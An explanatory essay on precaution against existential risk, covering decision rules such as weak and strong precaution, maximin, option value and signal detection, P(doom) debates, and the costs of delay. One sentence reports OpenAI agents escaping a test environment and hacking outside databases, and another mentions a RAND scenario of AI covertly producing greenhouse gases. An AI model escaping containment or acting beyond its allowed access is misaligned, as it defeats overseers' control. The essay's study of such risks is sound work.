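# Preemptive measures against irreversible existential risk: what societies can do in advance, and what it costs

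## Why some catastrophes have to be prevented before they happen

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers' lists of such risks include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence. A preemptive measure is a rule, institution, technology or norm that people put in place before the harm it guards against occurs. People usually make things safer by learning from failures. They build a machine, it fails, somebody works out why, and the next one is better. This has worked well for boilers, bridges and aircraft, but it requires people who survive the failure and can act on what they learn. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody, or only people who could no longer change anything important.

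### What makes a risk existential

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which grades risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal for its victims, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can recover from it or find ways to cope. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

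Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts them by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world with civilization intact but locked into a terrible form.

Most collapses of civilization would not count as existential catastrophes. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, cites a model of a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons. In the model, global temperatures fall by around 8°C, nobody can grow food for four or five years, and some people may survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand. This would be an existential catastrophe only if neither they nor their descendants could ever rebuild. Nobody knows whether they could, since no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of the world's population. Bostrom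 (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, leans towards expecting recovery, and thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent rebuilding.

A permanent bad lock-in need not kill anyone. One of Bostrom's examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Another is a rich and capable future that is "irremediably" flawed, by which he means that nobody could feasibly fix it. Harm is irreversible in the sense that matters here if the survivors could not undo it with any resources they had. Many local harms come close to this, but an existential catastrophe would also leave nobody unharmed elsewhere who could help.

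Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why he treats extinction differently from even a very large number of deaths. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest step between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger, because it also prevents the lives and achievements of all later generations. Not everyone accepts that possible future people count in this way, though Bostrom points out that one can reach a similar view from loyalty to a shared human project, or from a duty to pass on what earlier generations handed down.

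Philosophers have not settled how to word the definition, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* works through four broad approaches. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that Bostrom's definition sets the bar unnecessarily high, so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. The objection is fair if the category is used to rank what deserves attention. Bostrom himself says that an endurable risk may still be horrible, and gives a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an example. But the distinction matters in practice, because after an endurable disaster, however bad, people can change their institutions in response.

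### Accident, inquiry, correction

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, call it the worst mishap in the history of the American nuclear industry. It was a financial disaster for the plant's owner, but the average resident within fifty miles received a dose equal to less than 1% of a year's natural background radiation. The accident also revealed many faults in management, maintenance, operation and design, which other operators and their regulators could then look for at other plants.

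The country learned a great deal from the accident, with little harm to public health. It could do so because the people who had to understand the accident were alive and at work, and because the damage was limited. There were also other reactors where the lesson could be applied, and further years of operation would show whether the repairs held. Morone and Woodhouse report that social scientists who study decisions generally regard trial and error as a necessary part of handling any complex problem, because so much is uncertain at first that people are bound to make mistakes, and they improve by noticing them.

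Morone and Woodhouse list three problems that undermine trial and error. Some trials affect the whole globe. Some errors cannot be undone, or take centuries to undo, as when a toxic waste dump contaminates an aquifer. Evidence of an error may also come late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. They had pollution in mind, but an existential catastrophe would be both global and irreversible, and if it were sudden, the evidence would come too late for anyone to use.

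The first atomic test is a clear example of this difficulty. Bostrom recounts that before the test there was some concern that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but they could not safely find out by setting off a bomb, because if the fear had been right, nobody would have survived. They had to rely on calculation. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people must act on the best estimate they have, and at the time they could not be sure the test was safe.

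Careful societies take precautions against even smaller hazards rather than wait for accidents. Morone and Woodhouse started from the common assumption that American regulators had done badly, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process". Regulators built in protections to limit damage, sometimes assumed the worst when in doubt, and tested substances and procedures rather than wait for experience to reveal the dangers. Luck may have helped, as Morone and Woodhouse admit, and some harms may not have appeared by the time they wrote. The regulators' record is encouraging about foresight, but it covers hazards where people could survive mistakes, so it would be rash to infer from it how well the same habits would work where a single failure would be final.

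### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that societies were trying to foresee too much. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island accident, he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that there is no learning without error. The steam engine would never have met such a requirement. First models are rarely reliable and later ones improve, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will come is also very expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical after another, and the next generation will not have the money spent on this when something unexpected happens.

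Wildavsky built his argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988) around two strategies, anticipation and resilience. The chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to bounce back. His example is a biomedical industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases.

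*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book and several others, sets out his three premises. The first is that nobody can be certain of the effects of a new thing. The second is that the same objects bring both safety and harm, so blocking the harm also blocks some of the safety. The third, which Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice, is that the stability of a whole depends on its parts taking risks and sometimes failing, as when competing firms fail and the economy adapts. He concludes that resilience is the better strategy unless people can predict the change well and also know well what to do about it.

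The rule of sacrifice works where a part can fail without bringing down the whole, so it does not apply to an existential catastrophe, in which the whole fails. Wildavsky's test for choosing a strategy depends on how predictable the danger is and how good the remedy is, not on whether anyone could recover if the strategy failed. Short raises a related objection about damage to the biosphere, which may be nearing a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Short also notes that backups protect a system only if they fail independently of one another.

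Wildavsky was closer to this view than his slogans suggest. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe. They say such a society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Even the 1979 letter calls for balancing the two strategies, with anticipation for the most likely or most dangerous evils and resilience for the rest.

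One of his objections still holds. He wrote in the letter that people need either experience or theory to anticipate a risk, and that where experience is unsafe they have only theory, which can suggest endless evils. Bostrom adds that when a scientific analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be far larger, and most of the real danger then comes from that possible mistake. So existential risks force people to rely on foresight where it is weakest. Some preemptive measures will therefore guard against dangers that never existed, though trial and error is still not a workable alternative.

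### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes matters worse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they recognize or foresee them while they can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. While a technology is young, they could alter or drop it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, firms have built factories around it, customers depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this as a structural contradiction between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

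Collingridge recommended keeping decisions correctable by preferring technologies that people can modify, moving in small steps, and learning quickly while mistakes are minor. This is good advice for most technologies. It helps less with an existential risk, because conclusive information may arrive only with the catastrophe, when changing course can no longer help.

People can sometimes learn about a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice instead produced a mousepox strain that, as Bostrom reports, killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, so an accident that harmed only mice gave people warning of a possible human catastrophe. But it also made the danger harder to control, because the findings soon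 appeared in the open literature and it is hard to see how anyone could have called them back.

### Adding up a small yearly risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.2% a year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting safely through one year is then 0.998, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.998 to the power 100, or about 0.82. That leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe within the century. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20%, and that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgment.

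A century of survival is weak evidence that existential risk is negligible. A world with a yearly risk of 0.2% would get through a century unharmed about 82% of the time, so its inhabitants would usually see the same record as those of a perfectly safe world. They would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the yearly risk was below 0.2%.

The same arithmetic gives a way to compare measures.

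| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% throughout | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| Zero for ten years, then 0.2% | 16.5% | 86.2% |
| 0.1% throughout | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Starts at 0.2%, then falls by a fiftieth each year | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Ten years with no risk would lower the century's total risk by less than two percentage points if the danger then returned unchanged. Permanently halving the yearly risk would lower the total far more, but risk would still accumulate, only more slowly. The total levels off only if the yearly risk keeps falling, so a pause is worth most when people use it to reduce the risk that follows. The first estimate depends on the danger being spread evenly over time. If most of it is concentrated in a few years, such as those around the arrival of a particular technology, a temporary measure covering those years could lower the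 total substantially.

A society can choose in advance how it will make decisions when evidence is limited, for instance by adopting some version of the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle holds that lack of proof of harm does not justify inaction. A society can also stop or restrict a potentially dangerous technology, set conditions for its developers, and reach agreements with rivals who would otherwise continue developing it. It can improve its ability to recover, so that fewer disasters are permanent. It can also work on its culture, because many of the other measures depend on it.

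## How to decide on precaution before the evidence is in

A government that waits for proof that a technology is dangerous may get the proof too late. If it acts on every suspicion, it will block harmless technologies. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing between these two mistakes. Only some of the rules need an estimate of how probable the harm is, which matters for AI because people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

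### Weak and strong precaution

West Germany developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s as part of its response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. The principle now has more than twenty definitions, according to Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025).

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Officials can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much, or because the damage would be small and easy to repair. The principle also doesn't specify who has to prove what.

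The standard strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed a statement at the Wingspread conference center in Racine, Wisconsin. They called for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. They did not mention costs or limit the principle to serious or irreversible harm.

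Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that some scientists fear could help people make a pathogen. Under the weak principle, the government may require safeguards that are worth their cost, even though nobody has proved the danger. Under the strong principle, the company must show that the model is safe before releasing it.

In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that potentially damaging activities should stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto points out that this is stricter than "beyond a reasonable doubt", which corresponds to a probability between 99% and 100%. Taken literally, Blackwelder's version requires 100%, which no set of tests could provide. Wildavsky's complaint about ruling out one hypothetical danger after another applies fully to this standard.

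The precautionary principle began with pollution, but lawyers have since applied it to other risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to the existential threat from AI under international law, because it already extends to public health and to potentially dangerous technologies in general. If this is right, a state could not excuse inaction on AI by pointing to disagreement among scientists. It would still have to decide which measures to take, and the weak version of the principle gives little help with that.

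### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because none has been proved safe. A country that rejects nuclear power because nobody has proved it safe may burn more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people. A regulator who withholds a drug until its safety is certain leaves patients without a treatment that might have saved them. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

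Precaution can create risks of its own. When governments phased out CFCs, the refrigerants that were thinning the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes. Kaivanto notes that some of these proved toxic in animal tests, and that they could cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The phase-out may still have been well worth it, but knowing that requires comparing the risks of phasing out CFCs with the risks of keeping them.

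Sunstein's objection does little to undermine the weak principle, which lets officials weigh the risks of acting against the risks of not acting. He also kept a narrower principle for possible catastrophes. When people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein added that people should still consider cost and check that the precaution does not cause a catastrophe itself.

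Maximin needs limits because it considers only the worst outcome of each option. Suppose one option yields either 100 or minus 1,000, and another yields either 5 or nothing. Maximin requires choosing the second, however unlikely the loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, proposed in 2006 using the rule only when the threat is realistic, reliable probabilities are missing, the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.

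The last of these conditions is the hardest to apply to AI. People who think advanced AI could cure most diseases care a lot about the possible gains, and can reject maximin without denying that the danger is real. People have much less reason to reject it if they expect more modest benefits, or think the same benefits will still be available later.

### What waiting is worth

A government can usually delay a technology rather than release it now or ban it forever. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when people will later know more about the value of preserving it. A preserved wilderness can still be developed later, but development cannot be undone. Preservation therefore has extra value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until people know more. In the same year the French economist Claude Henry showed that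 planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose releasing a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Releasing it now has an expected value of 20 minus 15, or 5. A permanent ban is worth 0, so if those were the only choices, the government should release it.

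Now suppose the government can wait one period and then know for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting means giving up the first period's benefit of 10. There is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless, in which case the government releases it and collects 10 in the second period. If the technology is dangerous, the government never releases it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 times 10, or 9, which is more than immediate release is worth, even though immediate release passed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

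But the research might fail. Suppose the government learns the truth only with probability q. If it learns nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 9q, which exceeds the 5 from releasing now only if q is greater than about 0.56. If the research has a 50% chance of success, the government should release now.

The answer also depends on the probability of harm. If waiting is certain to reveal whether the harm would occur, it is better than releasing now whenever the chance of the loss is above about 7.1%. In an ordinary comparison between release and a permanent ban, release is better up to 13.3%. Option value therefore changes the decision from release to waiting when the chance is between 7.1% and 13.3%.

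Trial and error is the right policy when errors can be undone, so it matters that the loss is irreversible. Suppose instead that the harm were 75 in each period and stopped as soon as the government withdrew the technology. Early release would then be worth 11.5 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 65, where 65 is the loss the government would suffer before withdrawing the technology). That is better than 9, so the government should release the technology, watch it, and withdraw it if it does harm.

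So when release looks worthwhile on present knowledge, delay is better only if it produces new knowledge, which can include how to make the technology safer. If engineers used the first period to cut the chance of the loss from 10% to 2%, releasing in the second period would be worth 10 minus 3, or 7, and waiting would be the better choice even if nobody had learned whether the original version was dangerous. A delay in which nobody does the research loses the benefits of earlier release and gains nothing. The same is true if only widespread use can reveal the effects, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

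If the possible loss is so large that the expected harm from release exceeds the expected benefit, the government should hold back whether or not it expects to learn more. Release can become worthwhile only if the government learns more or makes the technology safer.

### Does expecting to learn call for more caution now?

Many decisions are about how much of something to allow. A country that emits a pollutant, for example, can emit a little more or less this year while scientists work out how harmful the accumulated stock will be. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting better science does not always mean the country should be more careful in the meantime.

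Expecting to learn more about a risk affects precaution in two opposite ways. A country can adapt its later behavior to what it learns, which is a reason to take less precaution today. But bad news would force it to cut back sharply, so it also has a reason to keep more in reserve. Which effect is larger depends on the country's attitude to risk.

Let u(c) be the benefit that people get from consumption c. Economists measure risk aversion, the dislike of uncertain outcomes, by A(c) = −u″(c)/u′(c). They measure prudence, the tendency to put more aside when the future is uncertain, by P(c) = −u‴(c)/u″(c). Expected learning justifies more restraint now if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

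P(c) ≥ 2A(c)

In the most common formula for u, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where γ is a constant. Prudence is then at least twice risk aversion, as the condition requires, only if γ is 1 or less. Economists often use higher values. If γ is 2, prudence is 3/c and twice risk aversion is 4/c, so the condition fails, and expecting to learn can be a reason for less restraint today. People who dislike risk more are therefore not necessarily more cautious when they expect to learn.

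Kaivanto notes that Gollier and his colleagues reached the same policy conclusion by restricting the kinds of risk instead of people's preferences. Their condition concerns harmful substances that build up through consumption, where each generation can still adjust. For a single act that nobody can undo, the option value of waiting is the more useful guide.

### Losses with no upper limit

These calculations assume that someone can put a finite number on the loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed what can happen to cost-benefit analysis when no one can. He was writing about climate change, but his argument also applies to other risks.

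In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, extreme outcomes quickly become so improbable that an analyst can ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution, their probability falls much more slowly. Weitzman pointed out that fat tails can result from a shortage of data alone. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, people who estimate its width from few observations cannot rule out that it is very wide, and averaging over the possible widths gives them a fat-tailed forecast.

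Now write future consumption as c = e^(−x), so that a large x means a disaster. Using the same common formula for u, the benefit of one extra unit of consumption is c^(−γ), which equals e^(γx). If the probability density of x falls only as a power of x, say x^(−k), then the expected benefit of an extra unit in the future includes the integral

∫ e^(γx) x^(−k) dx

over all large x. The exponential grows faster than any power can shrink it, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this means that people should give up almost everything they have today to make the future very slightly safer.

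Weitzman did not recommend that. He took the result as a warning that the answer depends on how the analyst treats the extremes. Putting a limit on the value of survival can make the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the modeling of climate policy, replied that the result holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. People do not behave as if this were true, since they accept small risks of death every day in return for modest benefits. If it were true, any remote catastrophe with a fat tail would justify spending all of society's resources to prevent it. Nordhaus also argued that societies can learn and change course before they reach the extremes.

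His point about learning is good for slow dangers such as warming but much weaker for sudden ones. His point about infinite value seems right for both. If allowing a technology and blocking it could each lead to disasters of unlimited size, both have an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them, which is a mathematical version of Sunstein's problem.

A less technical version of the same dispute is now part of the argument about AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* complains that once a calculation includes human extinction, almost any cost looks tolerable, although the severity of an outcome tells people little about its probability. This criticism is fair when an analyst uses a very large loss without carefully examining its probability.

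### Two ways of being wrong

Kaivanto's own proposal is to compare the losses from two errors. A regulator can block a technology that would have been harmless, or allow one that turns out to be harmful. The regulator has some evidence, such as a safety test score, and has to decide how worrying the score must be before it steps in.

The rule comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about picking out signals from noise. For any score, the likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that score if the technology is harmful, divided by the probability of getting it if the technology is harmless. The regulator should block the technology when the likelihood ratio is higher than

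R = [P(harmless) × extra cost of wrongly blocking] ÷ [P(harmful) × extra cost of wrongly allowing]

Each extra loss is how much worse the error is than the right decision in the same circumstances. If wrongly allowing the technology would do great harm, R is small and mild evidence is enough to block it. If the technology is probably harmless and very useful, R is large and the regulator needs strong evidence to block it.

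The quality of the tests also matters. Kaivanto measures it by d′, the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless technologies, in units of the random variation in scores. The table shows an example in which wrongly blocking a technology has half the expected loss of wrongly allowing one, so R is 0.5.

| Quality of the tests (d′) | Chance of blocking a harmless technology | Chance of blocking a harmful one |
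|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (very poor) | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 58% | 88% |
| 2 (good) | 26% | 91% |

With very poor tests, the regulator will block the technology at almost any score, because the score carries so little information that the decision depends on the relative harm of wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking it. Kaivanto calls this the red zone. Waiting for the test result is pointless there, so the regulator should step in at once. In the green zone, wrongly blocking the technology would do so much more harm than wrongly allowing it that the regulator should allow it without waiting. In the amber zone between them, the evidence can change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Better tests widen the amber zone. With d′ at 2, R would have to fall to about 1 in 6,000 before the regulator blocked harmless technologies as often as it does in the first row.

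The regulator has to apply the test to a specific measure, since a mistaken ban and a mistaken labeling rule cause different losses. A serious risk therefore does not automatically put a technology in the red zone. Any new danger the measure creates counts against it, which answers part of Sunstein's objection. If several measures pass, the regulator chooses the one with the largest net benefit. Wrongly allowing a technology also destroys the chance to decide later with better science, and Kaivanto adds this lost option value to the harm from the error.

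The framework's weak point is the source of its numbers, and Kaivanto admits that interest groups will fight over every one of them. His framework also shows why these groups might reach opposite conclusions. People who do not trust the science at all are in effect setting d′ to zero, and then the slightest difference in how they see the costs will lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no restrictions. The numbers are even harder to find for general-purpose AI. The regulator would have to list the ways people might use a system and estimate the costs of error for each, but a general-purpose system has no fixed list of uses. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can credibly identify these costs, which makes such systems a poor fit for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials he otherwise favors for keeping a technology in the amber zone. His framework therefore gives clearer guidance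 on a medical device that uses AI than on frontier AI.

### Which rules need a probability

Kaivanto thinks the precautionary principle exists largely because of a scientific convention. Researchers usually report an effect only if results as strong as theirs would appear by chance less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable for journals, but officials who take "not significant" to mean "no danger" are using a threshold that was set without regard to the consequences of being wrong. He argues that nobody would need a separate principle if everybody worked directly with probabilities and consequences.

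Henry and Henry (2026), in *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that science can put a probability on everything. One of them is the Claude Henry of the 1974 result, and the argument goes back to their 2002 working paper. They imagine a planner who weighs probabilities and benefits in the textbook way but disregards any scientifically ambiguous option, roughly one whose results depend on events to which science cannot attach clear probabilities. For a wide class of preferences, that planner makes worse decisions than one who also considers those options. This supports the weak principle, but it does not show that the ambiguous option is always the best one.

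The rules ask for quite different things.

| Rule | Does it need a probability of harm? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | No precise one, though judging whether a measure is worth its cost usually requires a rough one | A credible threat of serious or irreversible damage |
| Strong precaution | No | A threat of harm, and a standard of proof for safety |
| Sunstein's catastrophe principle | No | A realistic list of worst cases for every option |
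| Option value | Yes | The chance that waiting will produce knowledge |
| Gollier, Jullien and Treich | Yes, and how it may change with new evidence | People's prudence and risk aversion |
| Weitzman | Yes, including the probabilities of extreme losses | A limit on the value of survival, if the answer is to be finite |
| Kaivanto | Yes, at least relative to the costs | The costs of both errors and the quality of the tests |

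Decision rules that don't use probabilities still need some way to exclude made-up threats. Anybody can invent a worst case, and maximin or the strong precautionary principle would give it the same weight as a real one. Calling a threat "credible" or "realistic" is a judgment about probability, even if nobody attaches a number to it.

### Are the probabilities of AI catastrophe invented?

People in AI often give a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, known as P(doom). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. In a December 2024 survey of researchers that Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You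 Trust on AI Doom?*, the median answer for extinction or extreme disempowerment was also 10%, but a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of this risk do not come from any validated method. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using past impacts and a physical theory, but AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to justify costly restrictions, though not to forecasting in general, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept.

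More data may not settle the matter soon. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* explains that when a catastrophe has never happened, many different models fit the uneventful record about equally well. Someone who treats AI as an ordinary industrial technology and someone who treats it as a new competitor to humans can look at the same history and keep very different estimates, both internally consistent.

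In a joint essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have long criticized environmental predictions of doom attack the scenarios behind the numbers. In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied ways that AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but it considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly manufacturing greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough factories to heat the planet could not also make more warheads. Their question is a good one, and it shows how much a conclusion can depend on what the analyst happens to assume will not change.

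The two writers accept that AI could cause catastrophes, mostly through human misuse, and would rather governments worked on preventing those. They also say that every high-profile incident of misbehaving AI has involved models in training or under test. This is reassuring about the products people use now, but less so about more capable models later. Tests can also fail to contain a model, as in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a poorly secured test environment and hacked into outside databases.

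Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, takes the opposite side. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure is not precise. He uses it to express that several basic disputes about AI remain open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. He concludes that governments must act without waiting for answers, and that AI development should be paused now.

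The critics are right that 50% is not a measurement, but that does not make zero or 1% correct. A government that allows development to continue is also relying on an unproven estimate. How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the size of the possible loss. In the earlier example, with a loss of 150 and certain learning, the government should wait if the chance of harm is above about 7%, so someone who estimates 1% would proceed and someone who estimates 25% would wait. If the loss were 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and both would wait. When the loss is large enough, disagreement over the exact number does not change the decision, though disagreement over whether there is any real danger still can.

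Forecasters can do a little better than bare opinion. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast a range of AI disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and their accuracy may be some guide to the accuracy of the larger ones. So far the systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures deserve some weight, but they don't settle the question, because nobody can yet test whether a good record on small losses carries over to enormous ones.

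Who has to provide the evidence matters more here than the numbers. Homeland Security Newswire argues that people who warn of extraordinary dangers should provide extraordinary evidence, and cites as a model the calculations physicists did before the first atomic test. But Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and the others who ruled out a chain reaction in the atmosphere were working to build the bomb. Their example supports requiring AI developers to show that their systems are safe at least as well as it supports requiring critics to prove them dangerous. AI has no theory equivalent to the physics they used, so neither side can do such a calculation, and whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose.

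Irving's argument for acting under uncertainty is sound, but anyone who proposes a pause of limited length should be able to say what researchers could learn or fix during it. If they learned and fixed nothing, a government that accepted his 50% would have reason to keep the ban in place past its scheduled end.

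## What precaution costs

The kind of AI pause Irving wants would do some harm even if it worked perfectly. If AI would have cured diseases, some people would die of them during the pause. Existing dangers would also remain, because a new technology is sometimes safer than what it replaces, or protects people against something else. Somebody would also have to enforce the pause, and the powers they were given might be hard to take back.

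Economists have tried to measure the benefits lost to precaution and the dangers that remain. In their models, the highest acceptable risk of human extinction ranges from almost zero to more than 90%. The results differ mostly because the models count different things as benefits and make different assumptions about whether people can wait for a safer version.

### The case for innovation

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in reply to the precautionary principle. He argued that people should be free to innovate and that whoever wants to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction. Under his principle, officials should judge risks by scientific evidence rather than public alarm, keep measures proportionate to the likely harm, and count the benefits that people would lose.

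The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Max More would have the government show that a restriction does more good than harm. When the evidence is thin, neither side can prove much, so the two approaches lead to opposite decisions on the same facts.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued similarly in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that new technologies should be legal by default, with restrictions only where someone can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He thought courts, competition and social pressure could deal with other problems as they came up. His main example was the internet, where American companies mostly built new services without asking permission first. He thought governments that base policy on worst-case scenarios would also prevent the best outcomes.

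The best argument for this default is that the harm done by precaution is hard to see. Patients harmed by a new drug can complain, and so can their families, but a patient who dies because a good drug was a year late usually never hears of the drug. People therefore blame officials much more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, even when the two mistakes kill the same number of people.

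Thierer's default works well when people can fix problems later, as they can with most products, including most AI products, but badly when the first serious problem could be impossible to recover from. His exception for serious harm would cover such cases in principle, but the compelling evidence it requires may not exist in time.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has been in use long enough for researchers to estimate the effects of using it and of giving it up. In 2013, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had produced the world's nuclear electricity. They multiplied the amount of electricity by the number of deaths that coal and gas cause per unit, mostly through air pollution, and compared the result with the deaths from nuclear power. They concluded that nuclear power had prevented far more deaths than it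 had caused.

That conclusion depends on what would have replaced the reactors. Germany closed many of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which allowed Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha to study an actual replacement. They used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap. Deaths from the extra air pollution made up most of the cost of the phase-out, and they judged that the total cost was larger than the benefit of avoiding accidents and waste.

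The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a comparison works. Suppose that when a nuclear reactor closes, coal plants replace its electricity and kill 200 more people a year. Suppose also that the reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20,000 people. Closing it would then prevent an expected 20 deaths a year but cause 200. The deaths prevented would equal the deaths caused if the accident were ten times as likely, or if wind and solar, rather than coal, replaced nine-tenths of the lost electricity.

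This is Sunstein's objection measured in deaths. It's a strong reason to weigh both dangers instead of only one, but societies can survive either of these. The calculation also leaves out any contribution reactors make to the spread of nuclear weapons, which is the part of the risk that could become existential.

### A year's delay, counted in lives

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. Suppose a new technology would prevent all of these deaths but might kill everyone. How much safer would a year's delay have to make the technology to justify the deaths during that year?

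Call the deaths 60 million, to keep the numbers round. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it saves 8 billion × Δ lives on average. It breaks even when

Δ = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

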